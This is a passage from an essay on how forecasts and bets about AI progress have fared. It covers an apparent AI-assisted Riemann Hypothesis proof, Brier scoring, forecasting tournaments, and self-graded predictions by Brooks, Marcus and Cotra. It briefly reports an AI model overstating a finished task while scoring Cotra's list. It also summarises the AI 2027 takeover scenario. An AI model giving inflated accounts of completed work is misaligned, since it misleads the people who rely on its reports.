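| An AI writes out a proof, whoever found it | True, if Lean code counts |
| A person and an AI find a proof together | True |
| An AI finds a proof | Open to argument |
| An AI finds a proof autonomously | False, on what Alpöge has disclosed |
| People find a proof without AI | Not yet |
| A leading journal publishes a proof | Not yet |
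| Someone understands the whole proof | Apparently not yet |
| The Clay Institute awards its prize | Impossible before December 2028 |

The people-only prediction was closer than it looks. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had a draft proof of more than 900 pages, written without AI. Masullo says it has problems and is far from ready. If he had finished a correct version in 2026 and Claude had found nothing, Schwartz would presumably still have won his $200, but his win would not have been evidence about AI.

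The Clay Institute awards its prize only after publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Nobody has published a readable version, so the two years haven't begun. The institute also hasn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the money. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes its president, Martin Bridson, as saying that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

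Real markets used several of these wordings. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, which ran to the end of 2025, would have paid out even if a person had found the proof and an AI had only written it down. Another market, *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, counted only a first proof by OpenAI, so someone who correctly expected AI to succeed would still have lost if another laboratory's AI had found the proof first.

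*Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* was worded more carefully, with separate answers for people alone, AI alone and the two together. In October 2025 these stood at 3%, 3% and 8%, with 86% on no proof. The facts now point to the two together, but the rules also require peer review and publication in a prestigious journal, so traders who chose that answer have to wait for both.

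On the day of the announcement, Polymarket gave a 26% chance that the hypothesis would be "officially declared solved" by the end of the year. That price is consistent with traders thinking the proof was probably right. Someone who was 90% sure of the proof, but saw only a 30% chance that anyone with the authority to make a correct proof official would do so by then, should have paid up to 27 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the declaration happens.

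### Tasks without a checker

The proof checker Lean can pick out a correct proof from any number of attempts, so a model that proves a lemma only one time in a thousand is still useful. Without a checker, a person would have to find about five correct proofs among 5,000 attempts.

First Proof came close to that situation, because many of its answers were written in ordinary mathematical prose. Litt said that the models produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" along with their successes. The wrong answers cited real theorems but stated them too strongly, or contained a mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Even specialists found the answers hard to mark.

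Most of the tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet have no equivalent of Lean, since no program can certify that a biography is engaging or that a film summary conveys the joke. They therefore fall outside the large class of tasks, "anything you can definitely test", for which Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work. He finds that prospect alarming because the class includes making AI better at making AI. Understanding AI suggests that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Nobody has shown that this will happen, but the Riemann proof is not evidence against it.

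Parts of mathematics lack a checker too. In his February statement, Litt asked whether a model could make an interesting new definition or ask the right question, and Lean can't be used to check either. A system could prove every conjecture it was given and still be poor at deciding what to prove. Claude didn't have to find a question worth asking, because Riemann had posed his in 1859.

Explaining the proof is another such task, and AI's record on it is much less impressive. Alpöge wrote that he couldn't produce anything readable, and that the Lean code was "full of garbage" but compiled. He was joking when he claimed to have a written version of more than 250,000 pages, though many newspapers repeated the claim. The Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist James Maynard said that nobody yet fully understands the proof. This is only weak evidence that AI can't explain it, because by early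 December people had had about two weeks to try, and Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler.

A doubter could still turn it into a bounded prediction by saying that no AI will write an account of the proof by the end of 2027 that passes a specific test. The account could be at most 300 pages long, and after studying it for two months, three out of five number theorists chosen in advance would have to be able to answer an examiner's questions about every main step. The examiner would have to use judgment, as in any test of understanding, but could write the questions before seeing the account.

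## How dated predictions about AI have fared

Famous bets, such as Schwartz's on the Riemann Hypothesis, can't show how often doubters or believers are right, because people mostly retell the surprising ones. A better sample is a list of predictions that somebody published in advance and later scored in full. Several such lists about AI now exist, though many of the forecasters scored their own predictions.

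### How to mark a probability

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is a common way to mark forecasts that aren't simply right or wrong, such as a 40% chance that an event will happen. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a certain but wrong one scores 1, so lower is better. A forecaster's score on a list of questions is the average of the scores for each question.

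Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and another gives it 40%:

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025 | (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0025 |
| 40% | (1 − 0.40)² = 0.36 | (0 − 0.40)² = 0.16 |

A forecaster who says 5% does much worse than one who says 40% if the event happens, and slightly better if it doesn't. Over many such questions, always saying 5% beats always saying 40% if fewer than 22.5% of the events happen, the midpoint between the two forecasts. Someone who knows nothing can say 50% every time and score 0.25.

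The score also rewards honesty. If a person believes the probability is *q* but announces *r*, their expected score is

(*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first part is zero only if forecasters announce what they believe, and the second doesn't depend on what they announce. Tabarrok wanted bets to punish bluffing, and the Brier score punishes it without an opponent if the forecaster cares about the score.

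### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast the dangers facing humanity. The institute posed 172 questions and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three were scores on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY tests. MATH and MMLU also appeared in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, and QuALITY consists of questions about long texts.

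| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no forecast gives the superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts about 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. But all four events happened, so anyone who gave higher probabilities would have scored better, even someone who gave 99% to everything. The four results also share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

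The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to extend the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

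The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and carbon capture, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture.

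### The expert panel

In November 2025 the institute launched a panel of 339 experts on AI, economics and policy, who answer new questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies warn about. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Claude's part in the Riemann proof a year later seems to meet that description. This is early but doesn't contradict the forecast.

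The panel's clearest miss so far is on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The experts expected AI to solve 33% of the problems in 2030, according to a graph by the institute described in Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 hits 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score in late 2025.

The experts disagreed with one another, so it would be too simple to say that they were five years out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. Across all questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The institute hopes to find out who was most accurate on questions like this one and what else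 they believe, but it has few results so far because many of the panel's questions run to 2030 or 2040.

### Rodney Brooks and "no earlier than"

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published three tables of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel. He has scored them every January since and plans to continue until 2050. In most of the 43 entries, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. He attaches no probabilities, so nobody can calculate his Brier score.

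Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that his predictions have held up well but were a little too optimistic overall. Some people online called him a pessimist for predicting that electric cars wouldn't make up 30% of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 the share was under 8.5%. He also predicted that nobody would demonstrate a robot that could navigate almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026, and by his account nobody did. He was too optimistic in expecting a conversational program that keeps track of long-term context to be in general use by 2025.

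A "no earlier than" prediction is still correct if the year it names is much too early. Brooks's prediction of "no earlier than 2027" for electric cars counts as a success, although he now thinks even that year was probably wildly optimistic. If he had written 2019, he would have been just as right and would have told people almost nothing. He took more of a risk when he also gave a latest date, as when he predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that the work behind it had already appeared in print. He counts language models as a success for this prediction, but admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the next big thing would be.

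The Waymo entry is the most open to dispute. Brooks had predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he accepted that Waymo, Google's sister company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". Instead of marking the prediction wrong, he created a new category, "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he said would take longer but aren't what the companies had promised.

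Brooks's reason is that people still help the cars. Remote staff give a car instructions when its software can't handle a situation, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights. Some stopped and sent requests for human confirmation, the requests piled up, and the waiting cars blocked streets. Brooks also finds that the cars often don't stop where he wants them to.

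Brooks's description of the service is fair, but his 2018 wording didn't mention remote helpers, and he invented the category after the service existed. A neutral judge might well have ruled against him. He was stricter with himself over a related prediction, that no such service would cover 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he agrees to count services with remote helpers and still expects to be right. Waymo operated in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would need to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50.

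That mid-2026 update marks seven predictions before their dates, because he considers the outcomes certain, and leaves 19 open.

Brooks also keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives were making about self-driving cars in 2017. By January 2026 the dates of 18 had passed, and by his count none of the 20 had come true. His strict definition of "driverless" may explain a few of those failures, but probably not all of them.

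### Sixteen out of seventeen

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) sorted his predictions into high, medium and low confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

That is a good record, and it includes the prediction that AGI would not arrive in 2025, although Musk had said it probably would. But more than half of the 17 predictions say something will "continue", for example that hallucinations and reasoning errors will continue to haunt AI. Marcus was in effect using the "no change" rule, which the experts in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat.

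Marcus also expressed "high confidence" without giving a probability. If he meant 95%, he should have expected 16 successes out of 17, and his confidence was about right. If he meant 80%, he should have expected about 14, and he was too cautious.

The bigger problem is that Marcus scored the predictions himself. He had earlier called his seven predictions for 2024 "pretty much right on the money", apart from a possible asterisk for OpenAI's model o3. A critic gave the same seven 3.25 points. One predicted "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". Marcus could point out that he had named GPT-5 as the yardstick and that it hadn't appeared. The critic thought the new reasoning models of 2024 were a massive advance, whatever OpenAI called them. The wording allows both readings, so the two could disagree by several points without either being dishonest.

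Forecasters who grade themselves don't always report high scores. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has made 69 forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its 48% hit rate doesn't make Marcus, at 94%, the better forecaster, because the two were answering different questions. Someone who predicts new events should expect to miss more often than someone who predicts that things will stay the same.

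An outsider can reduce the problem by setting the grading rules early. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027, and states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The "on track" ratings are still forecasts, so the only settled result is the prediction rated clearly wrong.

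### Ten tasks for 2026

In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra posted ten tasks on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She estimated about an 80% chance that AI could do each of the five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. She therefore expected about five successes, four easy and one hard.

In her review on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she gave the position on 13 August:

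| Field | Easier task (80%) | Position | Harder task (20%) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Play the new game Slay the Spire 2 about as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for 20 | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 | Clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Not yet, but close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
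| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a very good ten-hour text adventure | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

Whether AI had met Cotra's prediction about the paper was arguable. AI had proved more than a dozen open results by then, but people told her that it couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper by itself. She felt that AI had met the prediction "in spirit" because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she made it.

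Suppose that nothing else changes before the end of the year, the visual novel counts, and the party doesn't. Cotra's Brier score on the list of ten then depends on how a judge interprets "write a paper". It is 0.22 if the judge accepts the paper and 0.16 if not. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect a score of 0.16 with these probabilities.

Cotra estimates that AI is reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted. The number reached so far is weaker evidence of this, because she would have expected about three by mid-August if successes arrived evenly through the year, and she saw three or four. Her estimate also depends partly on how close the unfinished tasks look, and two AI models, Fable and Sol, did much of the scoring. Fable at first counted the four-minute film as done, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

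Cotra was more clearly wrong about a measured trend. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of programming tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The best figure in January was 4 hours 49 minutes, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecast was clearly too low.

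### AI 2027, running late

*AI 2027* is an April 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. It includes many numbers so that others can check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as it had predicted. At that speed, a year of the scenario's progress takes about a year and a half.

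Here the believers in AI progress graded their own predictions and found that they had been too optimistic, which makes the result more credible than if they had judged themselves right. The AI Futures Project also says that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers' work in early 2025. It made that estimate before METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

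Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace doesn't refute the scenario, whose most dramatic events are set in 2027, and it isn't slow by ordinary standards. A doubter's prediction of no progress would have been much less accurate.

### Do tests fall early and the world change late?

Many people who follow AI believe that forecasters underestimate its progress on tests and overestimate how quickly it will be useful outside them, a view Cotra calls the conventional wisdom. The 2022 tournament supports the first claim, while Brooks's robots, the executives' cars and the promises of Musk and Amodei support the second.

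By contrast, her own forecasts for 2025, which she gave in a public survey in December 2024, were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A week after she answered, OpenAI announced a jump in the score from about 2% to 24%. She predicted that the leading companies' combined annual revenue would grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. Part of this error may come from a starting figure that was too low. A friend told her that revenue in 2024 was really about $6.4 billion, and the same growth from there would have given about $24 billion.

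Side by side, the forecasts missed in different directions:

| Forecasts | Tests of ability | Use, robots and money |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Much too low | Too high for climate technology |
| Expert panel, 2025 | Too low on hard programming | Mostly still open |
| Cotra's survey answers for 2025 | Too high on nearly all, except FrontierMath | Revenue too low |
| *AI 2027* | Too high on its measures taken together | Speed-up of programmers too high |
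| Brooks, 2018 | Too high on conversation with long-term context | Slower than his earliest dates for robots; Waymo disputed |

So the first half of the pattern held in 2022 but not reliably afterwards. The 2022 forecasters were looking about three years ahead and hadn't seen ChatGPT. Cotra was looking one year ahead in December 2024, after two years of surprises, and may have learned to expect fast progress. She is also one person, so her answers are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

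The second half conflates revenue, investment and productivity. Revenue shows what customers are willing to pay, and it grew faster than Cotra expected. On investment, Marcus admits he was "flat out wrong about investors" when he doubted that OpenAI could raise another large sum. Neither figure shows that people get more work done, because a company can earn a lot from a tool before anyone knows whether it saves time. The *AI 2027* forecast for productivity was too high.

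The evidence about robots and cars is the most consistent, but most of the evidence cited here comes from one man, who builds robots for a living and grades his own predictions. Even he underestimated how fast a physical technology can spread. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times when he wrote his predictions and 582 times eight years later.

### Most questions resolve "no"

The answer to questions of the form "Will X happen by this date?" is usually no. On Metaculus, the answer is no for about 70% of the questions on the main feed, and it was no for 80% of those in one of the site's tournaments for forecasting programs. These questions cover politics, economics and sport as well as technology. People ask about events that would be news, and most such events don't happen by any particular date.

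This makes doubters look more skilled than they are. Suppose that 20% of questions resolve "yes". A doubter who says 5% to all of them without reading them gets a Brier score of about 0.18, which looks skilled compared with the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%. But someone who knew only the base rate and always said 20% would do better, scoring 0.16.

A fair comparison is therefore with the base rate rather than a coin toss. A forecaster who scores 0.12 on that list has a quarter less error than the base rate, while the doubter who says 5% every time has more. A plain count of right and wrong answers would not show this, because the doubter would still be counted as right 80% of the time.

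### Tasks that are nearly within reach

Questions about AI are biased in the opposite direction. A precise question requires a task with a clear measure of success, and developers can most easily train models on such tasks. Cotra acknowledges that she picked her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that this makes them disproportionately easy for AI. People who build benchmarks also aim for problems slightly beyond what current models can solve, since a test on which every model scores zero for ten years is of little use.

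Suppose there are 100 tasks that people would like AI to do by the end of next year. AI has an 80% chance of managing each of the ten that are nearly within reach, and a 5% chance of managing each of the other 90. On average, it will manage 12.5 of the 100. If somebody writes ten questions, five about tasks from each group, AI will on average manage 4.25 of those ten tasks, or 42.5%.

The forecasters who said 5% and 40% in the earlier example would rank in opposite orders on the two lists, even though neither changes their forecast or looks at any of the tasks. On all 100 tasks, the one who always says 5% does better, with an expected score of about 0.11 against 0.19. On the ten selected questions, the one who always says 40% does better, with about 0.24 against 0.39.

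The remedy is to choose tasks by a rule that doesn't depend on how easy they are to measure, such as drawing them at random from a long list of what people do at work. Many of the tasks would then be like the wedding for 100 guests, and somebody would have to judge how well each was done.

### Short records and long forecasts

Someone with a good record on one-year predictions may want people to trust their longer-range ones, such as a doubter's claim that AI will never do something or a believer's claim that it will by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a similar inference in its 2022 tournament by comparing forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones.

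A link could still emerge, since there were only 38 questions and only some of them concerned AI. The next large batch resolves in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he hasn't, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, and the question will hardly separate the two groups. Both groups will have been badly wrong if he has, with scores of 0.98 and 0.83.
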